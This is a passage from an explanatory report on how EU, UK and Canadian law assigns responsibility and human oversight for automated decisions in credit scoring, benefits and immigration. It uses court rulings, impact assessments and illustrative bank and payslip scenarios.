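A bank that cannot run such a trial can use its existing records to compare decisions on applicants just below and just above the cut-off. Suppose officers refused 94 of 100 applicants who scored between 595 and 599, but only 21 of 100 who scored between 600 and 604. People a few points apart should differ little in risk, so most of the gap probably comes from the cut-off. If officers instead refused nearly everyone on both sides of 600, the original 97% would be almost no evidence that the score influenced them. This check covers only applicants near the cut-off,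 and it does not show whether officers defer out of habit or because their managers told them to.

If the blind officers refused 60%, the bank could record its hand-offs like this:

| Hand-off | What passes | How far it settles the next step | Who can explain it | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank to agency | Name, address and date of birth | Not at all | Bank | Bank's lending manager |
| Agency to bank | Score | Below 600, officers refuse 97% with the score and 60% without it | Agency for the score, bank for the cut-off | Bank's head of credit risk |
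| Loan officer to mailing system | Approval or refusal | Completely | Loan officer | Bank's lending manager |

The entry in the second row needs a date, because a new scoring model or a stricter manager could change both percentages. It is also unclear how a court would treat a bank whose officers refused 96% even when they could not see the score. The outcomes would match the "almost all cases" on which the CJEU relied, but the bank could show that it would have refused nearly as many people without the score. The CJEU did not have to consider such evidence.

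### What the person can ask to know

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, began when a mobile operator refused a woman, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had found that she was not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information, including a score, that suggested her credit standing was very good. It said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

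An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. Dun & Bradstreet provided nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done its duty. CK went back to court, where a court-appointed expert proposed that she receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

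The CJEU held that a person has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. It could be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed with different personal data. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one she had been shown, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference too.

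A company that believes an answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the protected material to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk. SCHUFA had cited trade secrecy in its answer to OQ, but since the 2025 ruling a credit agency can no longer withhold information simply by making that claim.

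A pipeline map is therefore the wrong document to send to a refused applicant. The scoring company still needs the map and a trace of the case to establish which score it sent and how it produced that score. At the invented bank, a useful explanation would also need facts from both the agency and the bank. The agency might calculate that one fewer missed payment would have raised a score from 580 to 610, but only the bank could add that the cut-off was 600. Unless somebody is responsible for combining these facts, the applicant could receive two accurate answers and still not know why the bank refused.

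### The case against the ruling

Uzan-Naulin, a lawyer at the firm Fasken, asked in the title of a commentary whether the SCHUFA judgment had opened a Pandora's box. It might have, because an agency's legal position now depends on how banks use its scores, and it cannot see how they do so. An agency can send identical scores to a bank that almost always follows them and to another that treats them as one factor among twenty. Under the CJEU's test, it makes a decision about the first bank's applicants but not the second's, although its own work is the same. The agency's staff also cannot reverse a bank's refusal, only correct the score. The same reasoning might extend to suppliers of fraud checks, identity checks or CV parsers, whose output can be just as decisive.

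Part of this objection can be answered. An agency can contractually require its customers to report refusal rates by score, so it can find out how they use its product. Sometimes a person also needs the score itself corrected. OQ wanted SCHUFA to erase data that she believed was wrong, and no loan officer could have done that. If the agency had no duties under Article 22, she would again face the gap in legal protection that the CJEU identified.

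The worry about breadth is harder to dismiss because the judgment sets no threshold. A supplier whose customers follow its output in 70% of cases cannot tell whether they draw on it "strongly". The EU's AI Act avoids this difficulty for credit scoring by basing duties on a system's intended purpose. Under the GDPR, a dated record of measurements at each hand-off would at least give the supplier, its customers and a court the same facts.

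### Article 22 in late 2026

Article 22 remains in force as the CJEU interpreted it, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of the digital omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the proposal would permit automated decisions under certain conditions, whereas Article 22 now prohibits them with exceptions. The three grounds would remain, but an organisation could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have taken the decision instead. A refused applicant can now argue that automation was not "necessary" because a loan officer was available, and the amendment would remove that argument. The change would help a bank more clearly than a credit agency, since the applicant is seeking a contract with the bank.

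The EU's data protection authorities wanted the changes clarified, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise among member states in the Council appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, kept the wording about a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but an accompanying recital still allowed an organisation to automate a decision that a human could have taken. Neither the Commission's amendment to Article 22 nor the May draft redefines "decision", so the ruling that a score can be one would probably survive.

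The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Parliament had none by late October and that the file had drawn more than 1,000 amendments. Earlier that month, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart.

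The United Kingdom has replaced its version of the article. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The law firm DAC Beachcroft explains that anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Most of the Act's main data protection provisions were in force by February 2026, according to nibusinessinfo's guide. The blog post *Rethinking creative fairness under the UK's new automated decision-making rules* describes the old article as a near-total ban and the new rules as an apparent relaxation.

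The Act does not set a percentage either, and *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, by the law firm Kennedys, advises organisations to watch for secondary legislation that defines "meaningful". *Humans in the lead* (2026), by the London public-sector technology body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, calls for review that is timely, competent and more than token. The comparison with officers who do not see the score would provide evidence on the profiling question. A bank whose officers refuse 96% without the score has grounds to say that they exercise judgement, provided that they also have the authority and training that the ICO's draft guidance requires. This would be harder to argue if they refused 60%.

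A British credit agency could still argue, as SCHUFA did, that it makes no decision. The CJEU's judgment came after Brexit, so it does not bind UK courts, although they may take it into account.

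## The EU AI Act: who must document, log and oversee each part

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets most duties before anyone uses a system, based on the system's purpose and the organisation's role. Under the GDPR, by contrast, whether a credit agency such as SCHUFA makes a decision depends on how closely its customers follow the score. Under the AI Act, the provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while the deployer uses the system.

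Most of the duties concern high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. Others have a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as sorting job applications, scoring consumers' credit or assessing claims for public benefits. A system with a listed purpose is exempt from this category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only "a narrow procedural task" or prepares material for a later assessment. A provider that relies on this exemption has to document its reasoning. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

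The Act would probably not have covered MiDAS, Michigan's fraud software. Under Article 3, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and the preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people. MiDAS ran on the agency's own logic trees. A pipeline map therefore has to include steps that fall outside the Act, because a fixed rule can lead to a refusal or a fine, just as a model can.

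### The timetable

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems with an Annex III purpose and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. An independent guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, puts these delays at 16 and 12 months. The regulation's preamble states that late technical standards and late national supervision had made compliance more burdensome than expected. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks the changes in the Act's text. The articles on logs, instructions and oversight kept most of their wording.

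### What the provider has to produce

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must draw up technical documentation showing that the system meets the Act's requirements, and then keep that documentation current. *Annex IV*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents that Article 11 requires. These cover the system's purpose, design, data and tests, and its interaction with outside software, including other AI systems. The entry closest to a pipeline map asks for a description of "how software components build on or feed into each other", but it covers only the components of one provider's system. Authorities can demand the documentation, but deployers have no general right to see it.

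Under Article 12, the system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer follow the system's operation. Michigan's log at least distinguished staff from software, but the Act requires logs to identify who reviewed a case only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database.

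Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose or another law requires it. Providers must keep the technical documentation available for ten years. Michigan's agency finished reviewing its fraud findings almost four years after making the first one. An agency that deleted its logs at the six-month minimum would have little evidence for such a review.

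Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions for use that set out the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits, the oversight measures and, "when appropriate", specifications for the input data. If a deployer connects two providers' systems, the article does not oblige either provider to inform the other.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation. A supervisor who watches a dashboard and can stop the process might be enough for some systems, because the article requires that people be able to intervene but not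 that they judge each case.

The rules for remote biometric identification are stricter. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration and border authorities. Even then, police may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the match. The Act has no comparable rule for hiring, credit or benefits, so it allows decisions in those fields to take effect without human review, though other laws may forbid this.

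### Suppliers, deployers and the people affected

Many providers build their systems from bought-in parts. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model, tool or service in it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts.

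Under the same article, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it clearly stated that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

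Article 26 gives ordinary deployers a shorter list of duties. They must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they find a serious risk. Where they control the input data, they must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Michigan's examiners lacked authority in this sense because they were bound by the logic trees. A deployer that uses an Annex III system to make or support decisions about people must tell them so, but need not say whether anyone will look at their case.

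Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a system. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to score credit or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The employer that sent 460 refusals without anyone opening the applications would normally be exempt. The assessment must contain "a description of the deployer's processes", the people likely to be affected, the risks to them, the human oversight, and the plan for dealing with harm. The deployer reports the results to the national market surveillance authority, using a template from the AI Office.

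Article 86 gives a person affected by an adverse decision the right to obtain from the deployer, rather than the provider, "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to most Annex III systems, but only when a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects and other EU law does not already provide the right.

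### A misread payslip

Suppose a city council handles housing benefit with three AI systems from three providers. System A reads the payslips that tenants upload and extracts their monthly income. System B estimates yearly income and compares it with a €30,000 limit to mark each claim as eligible or not. System C, trained on caseworkers' past decisions, predicts how likely a caseworker is to overturn a refusal. The council has set C to release a refusal automatically when that likelihood is below 2%, and caseworkers see the other refusals.

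One tenant earns €1,600 a month, or €19,200 a year, and qualifies. Her June payslip also shows her pay for the year to date, €9,600, and A reads that figure as her monthly income. B multiplies it by 12 and gets €115,200. Caseworkers almost never overturn a refusal when the income is nearly four times the limit, so C releases the letter without anyone seeing the payslip.

If A had misread €1,600 as €2,600, B would have calculated €31,200. C would probably have sent such a borderline case to a caseworker, who could have spotted the mistake. In this chain, a large error is more likely than a small one to reach the tenant unreviewed.

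All three systems may be performing as promised. A can meet its advertised accuracy and still occasionally make this mistake. B calculated correctly from the figure it received. C's training data came from years when people read the payslips, so it contained few errors of this kind.

The Act's documents would cover the chain as follows, if each system counts as a separate one:

| Part of the chain | Main documents | Written by | What they can leave out |
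|---|---|---|---|
| System A | Technical documentation and instructions, or only a reasoned exemption if reading payslips is a narrow procedural task | Provider A | What the council does with the income figure |
| System B | Technical documentation and instructions | Provider B | How often the figures from A are wrong |
| System C | Technical documentation and instructions | Provider C | Whether refusals rest on a correct income |
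| Hand-off from A to B | Input specification in B's instructions, when appropriate | Provider B | Whether A's output meets the specification |
| Hand-off from B to C | Input specification in C's instructions, when appropriate | Provider C | Whether B's errors mislead C |
| Refusals that C releases | Impact assessment | Council | How many there are, and that no person has judged them |

The Act partly addresses the connections between systems. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, including those arising from "interaction with natural persons or other systems". Provider B arguably should have made its system flag a sudden sixfold rise in a tenant's pay, if it had earlier payslips to compare. The council may also have failed in its duty over input data. However, Article 9 limits a provider's risk management to risks that it can reasonably reduce through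 design or technical information, so provider C could argue that it was not responsible for A's misreadings. These duties all concern preventing or withstanding bad inputs, and none requires a record of what passes from A to B, who checks it and how often it is wrong.

For a similar reason, an auditor would have trouble following the tenant's claim. If all three systems are high-risk, each produces a log, but Article 12 does not require the logs to share a case number. If A is exempt, it may have no log. The auditor could then see that B received €9,600, but not where the number came from.

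The impact assessment is the natural place to mark the automatic refusals, since it is the only one of the documents that describes a process rather than a product. The council could still write, truthfully, that "caseworkers review all uncertain refusals" without telling the authority that nobody reads the others. Article 22 of the GDPR might prohibit the automatic refusals. Under the AI Act, the tenant's best protection is the right to an explanation. If the council tells her that it refused the claim because she earns €115,200 a year, she will see the error at once. But she has to ask for the explanation, and she can do so only after the council has refused her the benefit.

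### One system or three

If the council's chain is legally one AI system, however, the council would be a provider, because it had the system developed and put it into service under its own name. It would have to write technical documentation for the whole chain, including the hand-offs from A to B and from B to C, and would need written agreements with the three suppliers.

Article 3 contains no test for deciding where one system ends and the next begins. The council uses the three products for a single purpose and chose the 2% threshold that determines when a person looks at a case, which supports treating them as one system. But each product came with its own name, instructions and provider, and Article 25 does not list connecting systems among the events that turn a deployer into a provider. Treating them as three systems is therefore the more natural reading, and it would also cost the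 council less.

The council might also become a provider by another route without noticing. Suppose provider A sells a general document reader with no high-risk purpose. If the council used it to help decide benefit claims, that could change its purpose and make it high-risk. The council would then take on a provider's duties for the document reader. Its access to the documentation would depend on whether provider A had ruled out high-risk use in its terms.

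### Standards on logging and oversight

Technical standards could settle some of these details. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible, to write standards on logging, human oversight and several other subjects. Standards written at the Commission's request are called harmonised standards. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers.

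CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard to appear, which covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its own work. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the standards on logging and human oversight as still under development.

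The logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May. Under its scope clause, it is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Its headings cover events that point to hazards or substantial modifications, and events that help a deployer monitor the system. None mentions hand-offs between systems, and a heading on the people who review results appears only under remote biometric identification. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that an international companion standard on AI logging had reached its final draft by June. The companion standard defines an information model for logged events, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025). A shared format would make it easier to join the logs of A, B and C, but someone would still have to make sure the logs carried the same case number.

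Germany's standards body, DIN, published the human oversight draft in August, and its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 October as the end of the comment period. The published contents list divides oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. These headings do not include approval of each case before it takes effect. The list does include "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", but again only for remote biometric identification. The drafters seem to have followed the Act in reserving case-by-case review for biometrics, though headings are weak evidence of what the clauses require. The draft also has a clause on testing for automation bias, which would be useful in any pipeline with a human checkpoint.

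To speed up their work, the standards bodies have adopted an exceptional measure that lets a draft skip the final vote if the response to the public comment stage is positive, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Comments from that stage are then held for the next version, so an objection about hand-offs might not affect the first edition. The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy, and on 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make sure the organisations writing the standards are more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

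Providers do not have to wait for the standards, but where one is missing or incomplete, Article 17 requires them to document the other means they will use to comply.

### The TechOps templates

Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) argue in *TechOps* that earlier documentation formats either cover only part of a system's life or fall short of the Act's requirements. They turn the Act's list of contents into three open-source forms that a company can fill in, one each for data, models and applications. The team responsible for each component completes its own form and refers to the others instead of copying them. The application form must point to the documents for every model and dataset the application relies on, but listing known uses in the data and model forms is optional.

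Each version of a form stays unchanged once complete, so a later reader can reconstruct what the system was like at a given time. In the council's case, an auditor would need this record to find out which version of A was reading payslips in June.

Lucaj and colleagues revised the forms using feedback from developers, platform engineers, legal and governance specialists, managers and product staff at several companies. They then completed the data form for a set of skin tones meant for checking whether image-recognition systems work fairly, and the model form for a neural network that picks out human silhouettes in photos. They tested the application form on a safety system for construction sites that uses live video and sensor data.

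These tests are good evidence that people can complete the forms for real products, but weaker evidence about connections, because each example uses only one form. A harder test would be to document one chain that spans several companies, plant a fault in a hand-off, and see whether an outsider could find it from the documents alone.

For the council, an application form would at least put A, B and C on one page with links to their documents. If A's form defined its output as "total pay shown" and B's required "gross pay for one month", a careful reader might notice the mismatch. But the references only link the application to its parts, not A to B. The method also works best inside one company, where teams can read each other's files. Under the Act, the council receives instructions for use, but providers A and B could refuse to show it anything more.

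### Fragmented responsibility and fixed roles

The payslip error raises a more general objection to assigning duties by role. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call the problem accountability fragmentation. An organisation that uses AI may not know about a risk because a supplier keeps the information confidential, because the supplier doesn't know about it either, or because the risk arises only when different companies' technologies interact. Placing the whole burden on one organisation makes it liable for things it can neither know nor control. Their main concern is AI that chooses its own steps, but interactions create the same problem in the council's fixed chain.

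Reed and colleagues would consider each company's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its ability to prevent harm. The organisation using the AI would remain primarily responsible. In the tenant's case, provider A's system misread the payslip. Provider B could have added a plausibility check, and provider C could have warned that its predictions assumed a correct income. The council set the threshold and could have had someone read a sample of the released refusals. Dividing responsibility this way seems fairer than blaming any one of the four.

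It is also hard to apply without fixed duties, because contributions become clear only after something has gone wrong, and only from records that somebody was already obliged to keep. Michigan's claimants were still in court against the two contractors six years after they sued. Under the AI Act, a provider knows before it sells a system that it must document the design and make logging possible. The tenant also benefits, since she can ask the council for an explanation without knowing that A, B and C exist.

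Reed and colleagues' approach would expose a weakness in the Act's roles, which is that they depend on product names and stated purposes that companies choose for themselves. A supplier can avoid the duty to help a new provider by ruling out high-risk use in its terms. If a consultancy connected the three systems for the council without putting its own name on the result, it would be neither provider nor deployer, even if it had designed every hand-off. Reed and colleagues want regulators to identify the organisations between developer and user that adapt AI for a particular use, but the Act has no separate role for them.

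Better records of who supplies whom would solve only part of this problem. Cen and colleagues describe mapping the links between organisations as a necessary step towards accountability. Such a map would link providers A and B to the council but not to each other, even though A's output is B's input.

The payslip case therefore supports adding a duty to the existing roles, so that whoever connects the systems has to document and test the hand-offs. The council is the obvious candidate, because it may be the only party that knows all three are connected. But it may also be the least able to do the work, since Reed and colleagues point out that organisations adapting AI to a particular setting often have less technical capability than its developers. The council would also need error rates and test access from A and B. Article 25 guarantees these to a provider that builds another company's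 product into its own, but not to a deployer that buys the two products separately.

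## Canada and the United Kingdom: public forms that ask where people decide

An impact assessment under the EU's AI Act goes to a market surveillance authority. The Canadian and British governments publish similar forms, so a claimant, journalist or auditor can read a department's own account of where software decides and where a person does. Canada's form produces a score that determines which safeguards a department must adopt, while the United Kingdom's is purely descriptive.

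### From answers to duties in Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. *Policy Summer Reading List*, by the advertising trade body IAB Canada, reported the directive's latest revision in the summer of 2025. The directive covers about 97 institutions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, nor does it cover systems that predate April 2020 unless a department has significantly modified them.

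The directive applies to any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. This includes triage tools and scores that an officer sees before deciding. Unlike the AI Act, the directive also covers fixed rules when they replace human judgement, as Michigan's logic trees did. It does not cover a rule that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18.

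Before a system goes live, the department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire. The current version has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points and 41 mitigation questions worth up to 77, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Questions about data can add up to 55 risk points and questions about impact up to 52, while the one question about the type of decision can add only 8. Departments earn mitigation points for measures such as consultation, audit trails and a way for people to challenge decisions.

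A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77) deducts 15% from its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, sets the impact level: up to 25% is Level I, 26–50% Level II, 51–75% Level III and anything higher Level IV. For example, a project with 48 risk points would score 28% and be Level II. Earning 62 mitigation points would lower its score to 40.8, or 24%, and move it to Level I, while earning 61 would leave it at Level II.

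The instructions also tell departments that do not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But on risk questions, a department that knows little about its system can end up with a lower risk score than one that has investigated.

The revised directive still requires more human involvement and peer review at higher impact levels. The wording below on human involvement and explanations comes from the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The peer review duties match the secretariat's current *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

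| Level | Human involvement | Peer review | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | None required | None | General explanation of common results, published online |
| II | None required | At least one expert | Individual explanation with any refusal of a benefit or service, or any regulatory action |
| III | Specific points for intervention; a person makes the final decision | At least one expert | As for Level II |
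| IV | As for Level III | At least two experts | As for Level II |

At Level II, a department must explain a refusal to the applicant, but a person does not have to review the case first. The 2023 text so allowed a system that scored no more than 50% to refuse benefits without human review. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, but the table of duties does not specify how much time or information that person needs.

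### Closing benefit files without opening them

Employment and Social Development Canada runs Employment Insurance, the federal unemployment benefit. It recalculates a claim when new information arrives, and since 2013 it has received about 300,000 recalculations a year. During the pandemic the number passed 1.7 million. To reduce the backlog, the department trained a model on past claims to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit rate, lower it or leave it unchanged. According to the department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the project, the programme can then close the recalculations with no predicted change and give priority to the others.

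The department's answers added up to 30 risk points. Eighteen came from questions about data, including four for using personal information, four for drawing on several sources and four for connecting to other IT systems. The effects on claimants added only seven, because the department described them as reversible, brief and slight. The other five were two for partial automation, two for the consequences of not deploying the system and one because the decision concerned social assistance.

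An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, from about the same period, sets a maximum of 126 risk points. The project's 30 points are 23.8% of that maximum, which makes it Level I. Its 29 mitigation points, out of a possible 46, were too few for the deduction. The department therefore only had to publish a general explanation, and did not have to obtain a peer review, notify claimants or involve a person in decisions.

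An earlier assessment of a closely related project, also published as *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, scored 27 points on an older version of the questionnaire but was rated Level II. In that assessment, the department said that the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation, which added three points. In the later assessment, it said that the project was not in such an area. Those three points would have brought the later project to 33, or 26.2%, and made a peer review and a public notice compulsory.

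The department also changed its answer about who decides, first saying that the system would replace a decision otherwise made by a human and later that the system would support an officer. Yet both assessments describe the model's role in almost identical words.

On a pipeline map, closing a recalculation is a point of effect for anyone who was owed more money, because they don't receive it. Unless the file was picked for a random spot check, no officer has judged the claim. According to the earlier assessment, the median loss in such cases was $300 and the average was $900. According to the later assessment, which omits these amounts, an officer will recalculate if a claimant asks about the file, but people who have received no notice have little reason to ask.

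Both assessments state that the model identifies claims with no change 90% of the time. The earlier one adds that only about 10% of recalculations change anything. If the 90% means that nine out of ten closures are correct, the model is no better than chance, since closing 100,000 files at random would also leave about 10,000 people with the wrong benefit rate. If it instead means that the model recognises nine out of ten claims with no change, the assessment does not state how many files with a real change the model closes, which is the figure that matters most to claimants.

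An auditor can learn from the form that the audit trail records every recommendation, the version of the system that produced it and any override by staff. However, the trail does not show who the authorised decision-maker is, and the system cannot give reasons for its output. Two of the answers are also hard to reconcile. The department reported that the system connects to other IT systems, but earned a mitigation point for saying that it uses the information in a closed system with no such connections.

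### Who checks the answers

A peer reviewer could have asked about that contradiction. Under the guide, a reviewer must first check the answers and confirm the impact level. But only projects at Level II or above need a reviewer, so a department that wrongly scores itself at Level I avoids the check that would have caught the mistake.

Even when a project is reviewed, the review may rely on paperwork. Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, reviewed a model for work permits by reading documents that Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) had supplied, according to IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*. This is consistent with the guide, which does not require reviewers to reproduce a system's outputs. A reviewer can therefore find inconsistencies in the documents without learning whether staff follow the process described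 in them.

Departments have also had to decide for themselves what counts as good enough. In testimony on openparliament.ca, Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told a parliamentary committee that departments had looked for "the acceptable standards or the bar that they'd need to meet", but that nobody had developed such standards.

The questionnaire worked better in a newer immigration assessment. Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025) describes software that checks whether students who want to extend their stay meet the programme's requirements. It can approve eligibility in routine applications but cannot refuse anyone. Files it cannot approve go to an officer, and in every case an officer checks for security and criminality and makes the final decision. The project scored 58 risk points and 69 mitigation points, which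 made it Level II. On the current scale it would be Level II with or without the 15% deduction.

This design requires human review before every refusal. The officers do not see the system's rules or analysis, which should reduce automation bias. But nothing prompts an officer who receives a routine file to recheck whether the student qualifies. The assessment describes final decisions as "based wholly on manual review", though for routine files that review covers only admissibility.

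Applicants see much less of the process than these assessments suggest. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports on a University of Toronto study that compared IRCC's assessment of its visitor visa triage with thousands of Reddit posts by applicants. The assessment emphasised transparency and human oversight, while applicants used other people's bank balances and waiting times to try to work out why their own files had stalled. Reddit posts come from people with reason to complain, so they cannot show how common the problem is. But immigration lawyers made a similar point from their clients' files, which contain no simple note of whether automated triage played a part. One of them, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, cited internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each application.

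A published assessment describes the system but does not tell applicants what happened in their own case, which is what they need to know. A November 2024 draft of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's revised directive proposed that departments document complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, which would at least have helped auditors. A department could use such records to calculate its override rate and publish it with the assessment.

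### The United Kingdom's recording standard

The British government introduced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021 and announced in 2024 that central departments would have to use it. The requirement is set by policy rather than statute and also applies to arm's-length bodies that provide public services or deal directly with the public. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public and tools that the public uses directly, such as chatbots. Councils and police forces can publish records voluntarily.

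Each record begins with a short summary for general readers. A longer part names the team and senior official responsible and any outside supplier, and describes the tool's purpose, data, model and risks. In several fields on the decision process, the organisation explains how the tool fits into its wider work, what information it gives staff, how often they use it, what people decide or review, what training they receive, and how someone can appeal. These fields come closer to a pipeline map than Canada's yes-or-no questions do, but they do not lead to a score, and a poor answer triggers no further duty.

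The ICO published a record for a tool that sorts emails about the register of organisations that handle personal data. According to the record's summary, the tool looks for emails from organisations that want to change their address. If its confidence in a match is at least 80%, it sends an automatic reply with a link to an online form.

This summary is enough to draw the first part of the pipeline. An incoming email is the initiation, a model classifies it, a fixed rule applies the 80% threshold, and the reply is the point of effect, with no human checkpoint before it. The summary leaves out whether anyone reads the email after the reply is sent, how often the tool misclassifies a message, and who would notice if a sender never completed the form. Having to resend a company's new address is a minor problem, but the same gaps in a record about benefit claims could hide wrongful refusals.

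Some of this information fits naturally in the fields on human review and appeals, but those fields are for descriptions rather than measurements, so an organisation can fill them in without giving an error rate or an override rate. A record also contains no traces of individual cases. A reader can reconstruct how the organisation intends the process to work but cannot check whether it does.

### How many systems have a form

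For several years, most British tools had no record. In 2024, the official collection held nine records, while the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had identified at least 55 automated tools in public bodies. The collection had grown to 33 records by January 2025, which the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised as slow progress in its report on AI in government. A National Audit Office survey published in 2024 found that 37% of 87 government bodies were already using AI.

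None of these numbers gives a coverage rate. The charity's list includes tools used by police forces and councils, which the duty does not cover, and the audit office's survey includes internal tools that do not affect the public. Calculating a rate would require a list of every tool in scope, which a collection of completed records cannot provide.

Canada has a similar problem. A federal AI register launched in November 2025 listed more than 400 systems, while published impact assessments number in the dozens. Many of those systems make no administrative decisions and need no assessment, so the gap does not show how many departments have broken the rules. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* is a more informative model. It lists the department's automated tools in a table with a column for each tool's impact assessment, so a reader can see when an entry is missing and ask about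 it.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Both countries' forms treat a human decision as a safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and concluded that it mostly does not work, because people are generally unable to perform the role the policies give them. Green also argues that the policies do harm by legitimising flawed tools. An agency or vendor can answer criticism of the software by pointing out that an official has the last word.

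In a 2019 study, Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict how likely criminal defendants were to miss court or be arrested before trial. Those who saw an algorithm's risk score predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they could not judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's. Seeing the score also led them to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants.

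The participants were not judges, and their answers did not affect real defendants. Still, Alex Albright's research on bail decisions in Kentucky suggests that professionals can have related problems. Judges there were more likely to override a recommendation of leniency for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores. Officials who override a tool can therefore introduce errors as well as correct them.

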